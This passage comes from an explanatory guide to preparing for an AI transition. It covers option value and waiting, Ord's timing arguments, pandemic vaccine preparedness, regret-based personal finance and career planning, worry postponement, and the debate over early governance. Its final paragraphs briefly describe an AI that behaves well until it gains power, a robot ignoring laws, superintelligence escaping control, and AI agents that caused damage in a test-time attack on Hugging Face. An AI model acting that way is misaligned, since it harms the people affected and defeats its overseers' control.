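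Suppose the hospital is also considering a $100,000 system that protects its medical devices. The system is worth $300,000 in today's money, after allowing for the unknown date, if attackers target the devices, and nothing if they target something else. The hospital thinks the two are equally likely. Buying now therefore brings an average benefit of $150,000, which is $50,000 more than the system costs, or 0.5C.

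If the hospital waits a year and finds out which kind of attack to expect, it buys the system only if the system will work. That gives it an even chance of gaining $200,000 or paying nothing, for an average gain of $100,000. With h at 4.5% and r at 3%, the year's delay reduces this to about $93,000, or 0.93C, which is still nearly twice the value of buying now.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the hospital isn't sure to learn the answer, because after a year without new information it can still buy the system based on its original odds. Waiting a year is better than buying now if the chance of learning the answer is more than about 8%. The required chance is about 4% when h is 1%, 22% when h is 17% and 70% when h is 50%. People who expect the transition soon therefore need much better reasons to think that a delay will teach them something.

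Waiting can be the better choice on average and still turn out badly. If the hospital has a 10% chance of finding out each year, waiting is the better choice by this calculation every year until it does. But there is about a 30% chance that the transition comes first, leaving the hospital unprotected.

The result also depends on how specialised the preparation is. If the hospital were 90% sure that the system was the right kind, buying now would be worth $170,000 and waiting to find out for certain would be worth $167,000. At these values, the hospital should buy at once if it is more than about 87% sure. Waiting a year can therefore be worthwhile for protection against one particular attack, but rarely for something useful in almost any future, such as a cash reserve.

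The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, a decision that cannot be reversed, and a chance to learn more. A system that the hospital can resell does not fully meet the second condition. If the hospital could sell an unsuitable system after a year for 80% of its price, buying now would be worth just under $90,000, almost as much as waiting. The OECD also points out that benefits, as well as money, can be lost irreversibly. A hospital that waits too long cannot go back and prepare.

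Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But people often learn only by trying something. If the hospital can't tell whether the system works without running it in one ward, it will learn nothing by waiting a year. Suppose a $10,000 trial would settle the question within a year. Running the trial and then deciding is worth about $83,000, much more than buying the whole system now. A small start can therefore preserve most of the option value when people would learn nothing by waiting.

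### Falling costs, rising chances and stale preparations

Waiting can also make sense if a preparation is getting cheaper. The hospital's quick training is worth $80,000 if it starts now, but waiting a year is better if the price falls by more than about 6% in that time. The more a preparation is worth relative to its cost, the further the price must fall to justify waiting. For a preparation worth five times its cost today, the price would have to fall by about 31%.

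The yearly chance of arrival, h, may also change, as most forecasters expect. Ord's curve implies an h of about 3.5% until 2029, 6.5% from 2029 to 2038 and below 2% afterwards. Kokotajlo's older curve, which the Forethought essay splits into presidential terms, gives roughly 12% a year for the rest of the present term, 17% for the next and 11% for the one after.

When h is rising, a quick preparation can wait until the risk of the coming year justifies it. The hospital should start once h × (B − C), its expected loss from a year of delay, is more than r × C, the interest it earns by keeping its money for that year. If B is three times C, that happens when h passes 1.5%. Ord's curve and the panel's are already above this, so anyone who accepts either should not wait for h to rise.

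Someone who thinks the transition is less likely at first could reach a different answer. Suppose h is 1% for the next five years and 4.5% after that. If the hospital waits five years, the value of the quick training rises from $61,000 to $65,500. But if the training takes five years, the same delay cuts its value from $47,400 to $19,400. The value of a slow preparation depends on how likely the transition will be once the preparation is ready, so the same forecast can be a reason to put off one preparation and start another immediately.

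Preparations can also lose value as trained staff leave or equipment becomes obsolete. If the benefit shrinks by 8% a year once the preparation is ready, h/(h + r) in the formula becomes h/(h + r + 0.08). At an h of 4.5%, the quick training then has to save 3.4 times its cost to break even, up from 1.7. At 17% the figure rises only from 1.2 to 1.6, but at 1% it rises from 4 to 12. This gives people who expect a late transition a good reason to avoid preparations that lose value quickly. It does not by itself favour waiting, since training done next year would lose value just as fast.

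Some preparations may become harmful over time. Ord cites American limits on selling advanced chips to China. He thinks that if the transition comes in 2035, these limits may have backfired, because China will have had thirteen years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. He therefore advises people who take late dates seriously to be less enthusiastic about plans that depend on the details of today's world.

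### Which work is best done early

Ord's July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, includes several of these considerations. Existential risks are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Ord argued that people are "nearsighted" about them. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger lay in another kind, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Waiting to choose a research problem therefore has option value, which is a reason to do specific work later.

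Ord gave four reasons for doing other kinds of work early:

- Course setting means finding out whether a movement is working on the wrong thing. The sooner it changes direction, the less effort it wastes.
- Self-improvement includes education and better management. A person who gets a degree at 22 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50.
- Growth means using work now to get more work done later, for example by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred extra hours of work.
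- Serial depth applies to work that people have to do in stages, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure of this reason, because he couldn't tell how many years ahead such work had to begin.

He guessed that specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He offered no data for these rough guesses. He also allowed that some specific research has to come early because it shows whether a danger is real, attracts other researchers, or keeps a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. Such research is like the hospital's trial in one ward, described earlier.

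In 2014, Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In the survey he relied on, 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the leading researchers among them said 2050. His own median for the transition is now 2038, twelve years away. That leaves less time for the number of recruits to grow, and people can now see more clearly what advanced AI will look like. Both changes make specific work more attractive than it was then. In his Forethought essay, he adds that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so each person's contribution may count for more today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

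He still defends slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting planning, the contract, writing, the publisher's delays and at least a year for readers to respond. He gives the transition a one in five chance of coming within five years, so he reckons that a book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no risk of being late. This 80% is the model's e^(−hL) without discounting, and a discount rate of 3% would lower it to 69%.

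The 80% depends heavily on his dates. Before discounting, a book would keep 43% of its value at the rate from Kokotajlo's older curve, but only 8% at a rate of 50% a year. Ord's other point is stronger. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose much of its value and still be the best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should choose it about half the time. If the transition is as near as Lifland and colleagues think, a book would have to be about twelve times as valuable as a quick alternative to be worth writing instead.

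Growth can make a project that much more valuable. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to help the poor. More than 10,000 people have joined in the seventeen years since, and Ord thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But he chose this example after it had succeeded. Many new organisations never grow, and a fair estimate for a new one would have to include those.

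### Vaccine factories for the next pandemic

Economists have done a similar calculation for pandemics, whose dates are also unknown. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) compared building vaccine factories now with building them once a pandemic has begun. They estimated the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1% a year.

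The programme studied would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, mainly to replace the 8% of capacity that wears out each year. It would provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world's population in a six-month campaign, reaching that coverage about seven months sooner than if governments waited.

They compared early investment with a prompt response, in which governments start building capacity as soon as the pandemic begins, before regulators have approved any vaccine, and build as much as suppliers can provide. Relative to that response, early investment adds $35 billion to expected costs and $539 billion to expected benefits, both in present value, so the world gains $504 billion. Nearly all of the gain comes from speed, because factories take months to set up and suppliers cannot expand fast enough in an emergency.

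Glennerster and colleagues use the same factor, h/(h + r), in their formula for costs. With a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 and their discount rate of 4%, a dollar that arrives with the next such pandemic is worth 20 cents today. Early factories still pay off because they would prevent such large losses. When the researchers halved the chance of a pandemic, the gain fell to $293 billion, and when they raised the discount rate to 6%, it fell to $328 billion. Waiting became the better choice only when they cut the chance to a twentieth of their estimate.

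Nobody knows which virus will come, so some of the factories will be of the wrong kind. The researchers assumed a 20% chance that no vaccine would work. Even if one did, only 30% of the capacity for that type of vaccine would be useful immediately, and another 40% could be converted within months. They dealt with this uncertainty by spreading the money over several vaccine technologies. Waiting would not help much, because people will find out which vaccine they need only when the pandemic begins. The researchers also assumed that drug companies would rent the factories between pandemics, which would recover 70% of the cost. Earning income in the meantime makes a preparation much easier to justify when the date is unknown.

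A country could start a programme without waiting for others to join. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion from a programme of its own, and that other countries would also benefit because they would face less competition for supplies.

The estimate shows that early preparation can be worthwhile even when the yearly chance is only 1%, but it does not carry over directly to AI. The researchers took the frequency and severity of pandemics from records of hundreds of epidemics since 1600, and they could measure what COVID-19 had cost. They also knew that vaccines work against many viruses. AI transitions have no such records, and most preparations for one are far less tested than a vaccine.

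### What the model leaves out

With a constant h, the transition is certain to come eventually. If there is a 20% chance that it never does, the expected benefit falls by a fifth, so a quick preparation at Ord's rate has to save 2.1 times its cost instead of 1.7 times.

The model also treats a loss of $300,000 as three times as bad as a loss of $100,000. For a family that would lose its home, the larger loss may be far more than three times as bad. Such a family can reasonably pay for a preparation that doesn't break even, just as people buy fire insurance though the average customer pays more in premiums than she gets back. But a preparation with a positive V isn't always worth making, because the hospital's money is limited and might do more good if spent on a new scanner.

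Some preparations are meant to change the transition itself. Safety research could make a catastrophe less likely, and a law could lower h by slowing AI down. The formula treats h as something nobody can affect, so it is better suited to a hospital protecting itself than to a government deciding whether to regulate.

The most serious difficulty is that people dispute both h and B. The rates in the table run from 1% to 50%, and all but the lowest come from published forecasts. Forecasters also keep changing their dates, so anyone who recalculated with each new forecast might repeatedly start and abandon slow preparations.

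Uncertainty about h also weakens the claim that we learn nothing by waiting. Suppose someone thinks h is equally likely to be 1% or 17%. If ten years pass without a transition, she should lower the chance she gives to 17% from one half to about one in six, because such a long wait would be unlikely at the higher rate. She learns something about the date just from the passing of time, but she learns it slowly, and if the higher rate is right, the transition will probably come before she finds out.

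B is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what form the transition takes. The hospital's B is $300,000 only if attackers shut down its computers. If only one transition in three would bring such attacks, B is $100,000 on average, which is no more than the training costs, so the training isn't worth buying whatever the date. By contrast, raising h from 2% to 50% only lowers what a quick preparation has to save from 2.5 to 1.1 times its cost. For a quick preparation, asking what it would save, and in which futures, is therefore usually more useful than continuing to check the latest forecast.

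## Choosing personal preparations and limiting worry

Few people can estimate the yearly chance of an AI transition, or how many dollars a preparation would save them. They can still compare their options by asking how much they would regret each one if the future differed from what they expected. This requires a list of possible futures but not their probabilities, which helps when informed people disagree about the date.

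### Six steps and a worked case

The regret of a choice is the gap between how things turn out and how they would have turned out under the best option for that future. Someone who carries an umbrella all through a dry day has a small regret. Someone who leaves it at home and arrives soaked at a job interview has a larger one. To use regret in planning for an AI transition, a person can take six steps:

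1. List the dates and outcomes you take seriously, including no transition at all.
2. List the options you would really consider, including carrying on as you are.
3. For each option, find the future in which you would regret it most, and estimate by how much.
4. Prefer robust choices, meaning those that do acceptably well in every future on the list.
5. Name your signposts. These are observable events, chosen in advance, that should make you change the plan.
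6. Set a date to look at the plan again.

Suppose the bookkeeper has $9,000 in the bank and adds $300 a month. She could stop saving and spend the money on travel, or she could save as usual. She could also save the same amount while keeping her skills and location flexible, by spending one evening a week learning work that software does badly and by renting a flat instead of buying one.

The table shows how well each option would turn out for her, from 0 to 100, with the regret in brackets. The numbers are invented for illustration. In the first two columns, software takes most of her work but she still has to pay rent and buy food. In the last two, savings make no difference after the transition, because she is either dead or has everything she needs.

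| Option | Transition within 5 years | Transition in 5 to 20 years | None in her working life | Transition kills everyone | Transition makes everyone rich | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the savings | 30 (25) | 20 (45) | 35 (45) | 12 (0) | 97 (0) | 45 |
| Save as usual | 45 (10) | 50 (15) | 80 (0) | 8 (4) | 93 (4) | 15 |
| Save and stay flexible | 55 (0) | 65 (0) | 70 (10) | 5 (7) | 90 (7) | 10 |

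Spending the savings is best in both extreme futures, but only slightly, because she would have missed only some travel by saving. The regrets are the same in both, even though one is a catastrophe and the other a paradise, because regret compares options within a single future. The chance of extinction therefore has little effect on how she should handle her own money. It may still be a good reason to write to her representative, but the table covers only her own exposure.

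Comparing worst regrets ignores how likely each future is, so it helps to check the result against some probabilities. On these scores, spending the savings is the best choice on average only if the bookkeeper is at least 79% sure that they will not matter. The threshold is higher unless the rest of the probability falls on a transition within five years, where spending does the least harm of the three remaining futures.

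The choice between the two ways of saving is much less certain. If staying flexible scored more than 15 points below the best option in an ordinary future, instead of 10, saving as usual would have the smaller worst regret. The ranking can also change when she adds an option she would never choose, which decision theorists count as a defect of the method. For example, she might consider buying a flat with a large mortgage, which scores 90 if no transition comes but only 20 and 30 in the first two columns. She rejects the flat because its worst regret is 35. But adding it raises the best score for an ordinary future from 80 to 90, which raises the worst regret of staying flexible to 20. Saving as usual now ranks first because its worst regret is still 15.

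The table is therefore better for ruling out bad options than for picking a winner. If the bookkeeper accepts any regret up to 20, both ways of saving are robust, whether or not the flat is on the list, and she can choose the one she would enjoy more.

Her signposts should be events she will notice anyway, and each should be paired with a step she can finish in time. If her largest client asks for a lower price because software now does part of the work, she could book the ten-week course. If her income over three months falls a fifth below last year's, she could cut her spending that week. A new forecast is a poor signpost because forecasts change too often.

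### Savings and pensions

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) for people who fear that AI will destroy everything of value. He thinks this is very likely if AGI comes reasonably soon, yet he tells readers to save for retirement nearly as much as they otherwise would. He argues that an ordinary future may still happen, and that people unprepared for one will feel the strain long before it arrives. He adds that money would also be very useful in some of the stranger futures.

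He adds that pension savings, at least in the United States, are easier to withdraw than people assume. An American can empty a retirement account in about a week by paying a 10% penalty plus income tax. The penalty on $9,000 would be $900, and the account's tax advantages can be worth more than that within a few years.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts even more weight on saving. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), he recommends building significant savings because he expects human wages to collapse eventually. But 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* argues that average wages will rise before they fall, because automation creates wealth and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Todd in May 2026, summarises a model by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold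 even after AGI, then crash years later. If something like this happened, people would have some years of higher wages in which to save. But this is only a model, and wages in some jobs, such as bookkeeping, can fall even while the average rises.

John-Clark Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) gives the opposite advice, beginning with a suggestion to take the family trip to Italy now. If AGI goes well, he argues, everybody will be so much richer that the money saved will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly they may be dead. He thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than to save it until after 2050, though he does not recommend running up credit card debt.

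Levin's conclusion depends on his dates for AGI. In the discussion below the list, he puts the chance of AGI at more than 50% before 2030 and more than 80% before 2037. By the expert panel's figures, there is a roughly even chance that AGI will not yet exist when the bookkeeper turns 67 in 2058, in which case she would need an ordinary pension.

Some of his readers also disagreed with him about money after a transition, arguing that people should accumulate capital before their labour loses its value, since goods will become cheaper and shares in AI companies may soar. Levin accepts that some investments could multiply enormously, but he expects catastrophes, or governments that distribute wealth differently, to reduce what savers can count on. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI able to replace workers will make factories and data centres more important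 relative to people. But the essay is mainly about society losing its reasons to care for people, and it warns against reading "capital" as just money. It gives little reason to think that $9,000 would protect anyone.

Separating an emergency fund from a pension resolves much of this disagreement. A commenter under Levin's list, apparently Levin himself, supports emergency savings but says that most readers will not have time to save enough to live on for life. Nobody in the discussion argues against having a few months' wages in the bank. The dispute is over money for the 2050s and later, and it depends on how likely the transition is to come late or never. After a run of new AI systems, one commenter on *No one in my org puts money in their pension* came to regret every pension contribution, less because the median date had moved than because the latest plausible dates had moved closer.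 Those late dates are the right part of the forecast to look at, but a week of product launches is weak evidence about them. Anyone who takes Ord's range seriously still has to provide for decades of possible late dates.

### Debt

Mowshowitz advises against borrowing money in the expectation that the world will end before it has to be repaid, except for a mortgage. He asks people who borrow money due in 2033 what they will do if the world is still there that year. If they plan to repay, they have to start preparing now and so have not gained much, and if they don't, they will be in serious trouble should they have the date wrong.

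Todd is more favorable to debt in his guide, where he suggests that long-term fixed-rate loans could pay off in an AI-driven economic boom. Mowshowitz also sees some value in fixing a low rate for many years. Both are thinking of a future in which interest rates or incomes rise a great deal while the borrower's payments stay the same. But the same transition could also take away the borrower's wage. A fixed-rate loan is therefore much safer for someone with substantial assets than for the bookkeeper, who would be borrowing against income from work that software may soon do.

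A mortgage also makes it harder to move. Mowshowitz tells buyers to consider how hard it would be psychologically to undo the purchase. The bookkeeper could reasonably buy a flat if she would be willing to sell it within a year and could cover the payments for six months without work.

### Work

Mowshowitz's 2023 advice on work has held up only in part. He thought it impossible to know when AI would replace a particular job, and told people not to abandon theirs yet. That still seems sensible. He also suggested learning to code, because if AI ended the demand for coding, people would have bigger problems. AI now writes much of the code, and Todd says that engineers who review it are busier and more valuable than ever. If so, knowing how to code is still useful, but for checking what AI writes.

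According to Qureshi's summary, Todd now recommends skills that are hard to automate, such as complex physical work, dealing with people and making judgements in messy situations. He also recommends skills that make AI more useful, or that produce things people would buy far more of if they were cheaper. He gives filing an annual tax return as an example of work that doesn't qualify, because people wouldn't file more returns if the price fell. A bookkeeper whose clients mainly pay her to do their returns therefore has a good reason to move towards advising them.

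He uses two cases to show that automating part of a job can leave more people doing it. American radiologists spend only about a third of their time on images, and although AI reads images well, their numbers have grown and they earn around $500,000 a year. Cash machines halved the staff each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers rose for twenty years before falling when customers began banking on their phones. These are real outcomes, so they are better evidence than most advice about AI offers. But in both cases machines did only part of the job, so we can infer little from them about a transition in which AI can do nearly all of it.

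Todd also thinks it makes little sense for a student who could become a consultant to retrain as a plumber. White-collar wages may fall and plumbers' wages may rise, but the gap is large, so it could be a long time before plumbers earn more. For someone who was already undecided between college and a trade, he thinks AI strengthens the case for the trade. Commenters on Mowshowitz's essay disagreed about which jobs are safe. One recommended becoming a therapist or tutor, and another expected AI to do both jobs within a few years.

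In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd describes three futures: AGI by about 2030, a somewhat slower path through the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last several decades. He thinks most people should not act as if only the next three years mattered. A new student may not graduate before an early transition, but could have far more influence after ten years in government. Someone already senior gains less from further preparation and can concentrate on the early dates. Todd is discussing careers that help society, but the reasoning also applies to training for one's own benefit.

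### Children and emergency supplies

Mowshowitz tells people who want children to have them. He thinks that a life is worth having even if it ends early and that children give their parents hope and a reason to do their best. Levin advises people not to rush, because he expects fertility medicine in the 2030s to make having a baby in one's forties about as routine as it is in one's thirties today. Some of Mowshowitz's readers object to having children at all. One would love to have them but does not want them to die young, and another fears that AI could make them suffer terribly.

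Part of this disagreement is about values, because no forecast can settle whether a short life is worth starting. Levin's advice, however, relies on a factual prediction. A woman who waits from 38 to 46 for a treatment that does not arrive may have permanently lost her chance, and he gives no evidence that it will arrive by then. His other reason, that women who feel hurried settle for the wrong partner, is a better argument for waiting, but it has nothing to do with AI.

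Emergency supplies would help if a cyberattack or an epidemic interrupted deliveries for a few weeks, though they would be useless if everyone died and hardly needed if life carried on as usual. Food and water for two weeks cost little if the household later eats the food. Levin also suggests copying irreplaceable photographs and documents to an offline drive, which takes an afternoon and protects them against ordinary computer failure as well.

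Todd's 2024 guide goes further and suggests securing a safe place outside the city and citizenship in a country likely to control the wealth from AI. Both could matter a great deal in some futures, but moving may take the bookkeeper away from her clients and friends, and immigration can take years. These steps are reasonable for someone who already wanted to move, but anyone else would be giving up a lot to protect against something that may not happen.

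### Doing only what was worth doing anyway

Mowshowitz says that any steps people would be glad to have taken in every future are ones they should have taken already. *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI* likewise concludes that people can do little to prepare "except wait". The first item on its list is staying alive, by exercising, eating healthy food and avoiding alcohol. *The Personal Implications of AGI Realism* also advises people to look after their health and relationships, whether they expect a utopia or a catastrophe. Levin agrees about relationships, and warns that someone who dies on a motorcycle may miss out on a much longer life made possible by AI medicine.

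A robust choice has to do well even if no transition happens, so nearly all of them are worth making without AI. This is a strength of advice to make such choices, because people who follow it lose little if the forecasters are wrong. It also means that someone who already has savings, good health, close friends and adaptable skills may have very little left to do.

AI can still change how much preparation is worth doing. A bookkeeper who would otherwise keep three months' wages in reserve may sensibly aim for six, because she could lose several clients to software in the same year. AI can also change which course she takes. One contributor to the forum discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suspects that for someone whose job AI will soon automate, being able to change direction quickly is worth more than savings.

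No AI transition has happened, so none of these writers has evidence of how people who took their advice would fare in one. Their confidence should therefore count for little where they disagree. An unsigned note under Mowshowitz's essay, apparently his, says that he no longer endorses quite everything in it but that the core messages still seem true.

### How overreaction shows

Mowshowitz believes that people who worry about AI seldom react in proportion to what they believe. Many ignore the subject and live as if there were no risk. He thinks they miss chances to help themselves and the world, but that others do much worse by overreacting.

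Mowshowitz gives three examples. The first is the staff of RAND, the American research organisation that planned nuclear strategy, who he says did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough. A reader searched for a source, found none and asked for one, so the story may be a legend. The second is religious believers who expected Judgement Day, often on a named date, and made choices that were poor even given their beliefs. The third, more recent example is Cate Hall, whose past behaviour he tells readers not to repeat. He says that he saw others behave similarly and that another observer reported dozens of cases. Hall has since said openly that she was badly wrong.

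He attributes these recent cases mostly to an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others around them hold it, and each new believer makes it look better supported. Ten friends who all expect the end by 2028 may have got the date from the same blog post. Someone facing a large decision can check for this by asking each friend where the date came from and discussing the decision with somebody outside the group.

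Making an irreversible choice that only makes sense if the transition comes by a particular year is a clear sign of overreaction. So is taking on large debts, especially with no plan to repay them. Both make it harder to change one's mind, because admitting the mistake then has serious consequences. People sometimes make such choices because others question their sincerity, which Mowshowitz calls a very bad reason. He argues that warning others about AI, or working to make it safer, requires far less certainty than staking everything one owns on its arrival.

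People may also overreact by dropping friends who don't share their fears, or by working every weekend because they expect the next two years to decide everything. Mowshowitz thinks people who give up normal life lose their ability to relate to others, and that burnt-out people don't help reduce the danger. He also thinks living only for pleasure can be fun for a day or a month but then feels empty, and that even the earliest forecasts he had seen left enough time for people to face the consequences.

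He does accept some adjustment, such as moving the things one most wants to do a little earlier. The bookkeeper can pay for one trip to Italy from this year's income without emptying her account. Before making a larger choice, she could ask whether she could recover from it if life in 2035 is much the same as now. One commenter warns that extreme stress can bring on psychosis, and that people under such stress may feel that nobody else is taking the situation seriously. The commenter says the psychosis is usually recoverable if the person does nothing irreversible, and recommends talking to someone who can recognise it.

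### Postponing worry

A sound plan may not stop the worry. One technique is to postpone worrying until a set time of day. Krzikalla, Buhlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Worry Postponement From the Metacognitive Perspective*, tested this at a German clinic on 47 people with generalised anxiety disorder and 35 with hypochondriasis, a persistent fear of having a serious illness. They randomly assigned participants to the treatment or a waiting list.

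The treatment comes from a theory that people go on worrying partly because they believe they cannot control it. If someone can put a worry off until six o'clock, she has evidence that she has some control. The participants followed these steps:

1. Choose a time later in the day for worrying, and allow no more than 30 minutes.
2. When a worry comes up before then, acknowledge it with a prepared sentence, such as "Another worry arises, I acknowledge it, and now I let it go."
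3. Do not follow the thought any further, but do not fight it either.
4. Leave the worrying for the chosen time.
5. After six days, look back at what happened and whether worry was as uncontrollable as it seemed.

A therapist explained the method in a 90-minute session and reviewed the results with each person in a one-hour session a week later. Among people with generalised anxiety disorder, the treated group's average score fell from 63 to 54 on a worry scale that runs from 16 to 80, while the waiting-list group's fell from 65 to 62. By the researchers' criterion, 40% of the treated group had recovered, compared with 9% of the waiting-list group. The difference between the groups was large, at 0.82 standard deviations, but with about twenty people in each, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.47. The treated group's scores remained lower four weeks later, but by then there was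 no untreated group to compare them with.

The result for health anxiety was weaker. The treated patients finished with a worry score of about 53, almost the same as the waiting list's 52. But by chance in the random assignment, the treated patients had started with a higher score, 64 compared with 57, so they improved more. Only 28 people with health anxiety completed the second set of questionnaires, too few to tell whether the technique fails for them.

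Patients on the waiting list had no sessions with a therapist, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention or from expecting to get better. After treatment, the treated patients' belief that worry is uncontrollable was not clearly lower than that of patients on the waiting list, which casts some doubt on the theory behind the treatment. An earlier study of patients with generalised anxiety disorder found no benefit from an older version, in which people worry at the same time and place every day so that other places stop triggering worry. That version had done better with children and psychology students, mainly by reducing the time they spent worrying.

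Nobody joined the trial because of worry about AI. Someone who dreads AI every evening may resemble the patients with generalised anxiety disorder, who worried about uncertain future events, or, if she keeps searching for news that will reassure her, she may also resemble those with health anxiety. She would lose little by trying the method for six days. If worry has been spoiling her sleep or work for months, she should see a therapist, as the participants did, instead of relying on a list of steps.

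### Limits on news and fixed review dates

Todd discusses "information hygiene" as a personal preparation, alongside saving and skills, in the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025). Someone who limits her news has decided when she will look next and what she will look for. That makes her different from people who are too frightened to take a cancer test, though the two could look similar. She is more like a woman who has a mammogram whenever one is due but does not search for symptoms every night in between.

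The bookkeeper could turn off alerts about AI and read one weekly summary on Saturday morning. She would miss very little that she could act on, because her signposts come from her clients and her bank statements. Keeping the reading well away from her worry time would also help, since people who have just been worrying pay more attention to threats. The German trial did not test limits on news, so this advice is an inference from research on worry and may not work for everyone. Someone who works in AI policy will need to read much more often.

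How often to review the plan depends on how soon one thinks the transition might come. The chance that it arrives between half-yearly reviews is about 2% at the rate implied by Ord's forecast, and 22% at the rate implied by the newest forecast from Lifland and colleagues. Someone who believes the latter forecast would do better to review every three months.

At each review, the bookkeeper can check whether a signpost has appeared, whether her savings are on track, and whether any option has become cheaper or is about to disappear. She can also add a future she had not thought of and work out her regrets again. If she reads something alarming between reviews, she writes it down for the next one, unless it matches a signpost or requires action before then. She postpones the decision much as the patients postponed their worries. But if she skips two reviews in a row because she cannot face the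 subject, she has started avoiding it.

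## What early preparation by researchers and governments can achieve

The bookkeeper can save money and learn new skills on her own, but she cannot negotiate a treaty, inspect an AI company or work out how to make an AI system do what its makers intend. Researchers, companies and governments have to do that work, and most of it takes years. Her share in it is tiny, so the value of her share depends on what the whole effort achieves. Some people began working on the dangers of advanced AI about twenty years ago, long enough ago that we can look at the results.

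### Problems that later AI could solve

One reason to put off such work is that better AI may soon do it for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider this argument at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They have in mind a period in which AI takes over research and produces a century of technical progress within ten years, which would involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to the argument, if superintelligence does not do what people want, it will take control, and nobody will benefit from other preparation. If it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems better than we can. Alignment, the work of making AI do what people want, would therefore be the only thing worth working on now.

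MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that work on some problems can wait. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, extra spending on current methods will help patients only until that happens. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to know the subject.

Other problems may arise before AI is able to help solve them. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Nobody could then use a later, better AI to restore the old government, because the group would own that AI.

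Some opportunities to act will also have passed by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Rules that diplomats settle next year could therefore still apply when companies start mining asteroids. Governments are also setting norms for autonomous weapons now, which may affect how many armed drones they build later.

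Superintelligence would not necessarily speed up negotiations much. It might draft a treaty in a minute, but governments would still have to agree to it. Officials also need time to learn to use AI and to trust it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. Changing the rules on purchasing and secrecy is slow, but governments can start at any time.

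MacAskill and Moorhouse's most original argument is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of getting there first and then controlling everything. It should prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources, because a fifth of such enormous wealth would already give its people nearly all they could want. Once a country has won, it has no reason to share. The United States and China could therefore agree now that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises would be very hard to make credible. A government confident of winning would also demand much more than a fifth.

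They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, and they argue that much of the preparation would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary. For example, a company can promise to add certain safeguards if its tests reveal a specific dangerous ability, and until then it pays only for the tests. This isn't true of everything they suggest. Slowing AI down, which they also discuss, would delay new medicines as well as new dangers, and that delay would do serious harm if the danger were not real.

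### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, describes a difficulty in preparing for any new technology. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many jobs, buildings and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust from untarred roads. The commissioners could still have influenced how towns grew up around the car, but they didn't know they needed to.

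MacAskill and Moorhouse stress one side of the dilemma, the disadvantages of acting late, while people who would rather adapt stress the difficulty of knowing what to do early. Collingridge concluded that because foresight is so poor, people should make decisions they can correct, look for mistakes, keep alternatives open and prefer technologies that are easy to change. This favours starting early without committing to one detailed plan. For instance, legislators can easily amend a rule that makes companies report accidents, but a treaty that bans one design of AI would be hard to change if that design turned out to be the safe one.

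MacAskill and Moorhouse take a similar view. They say nobody in 1925 could have foreseen the next century's problems, so they prefer measures that improve many kinds of decisions. However, people can correct a mistake only if they survive it, which is also the weakness in LeCun's comparison with airliners.

### The case for adapting

The best-known case for adaptation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society as earlier technologies did, and they doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence that escapes control. They think organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign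 it. An AI might also behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave. They regard this as an important engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI.

OpenAI noticed the failure behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and tightened its controls, as people who favor giving AI important work gradually would predict. But the AI agents did the damage during a test, before anyone had trusted them with such work, so that approach would not have prevented it.

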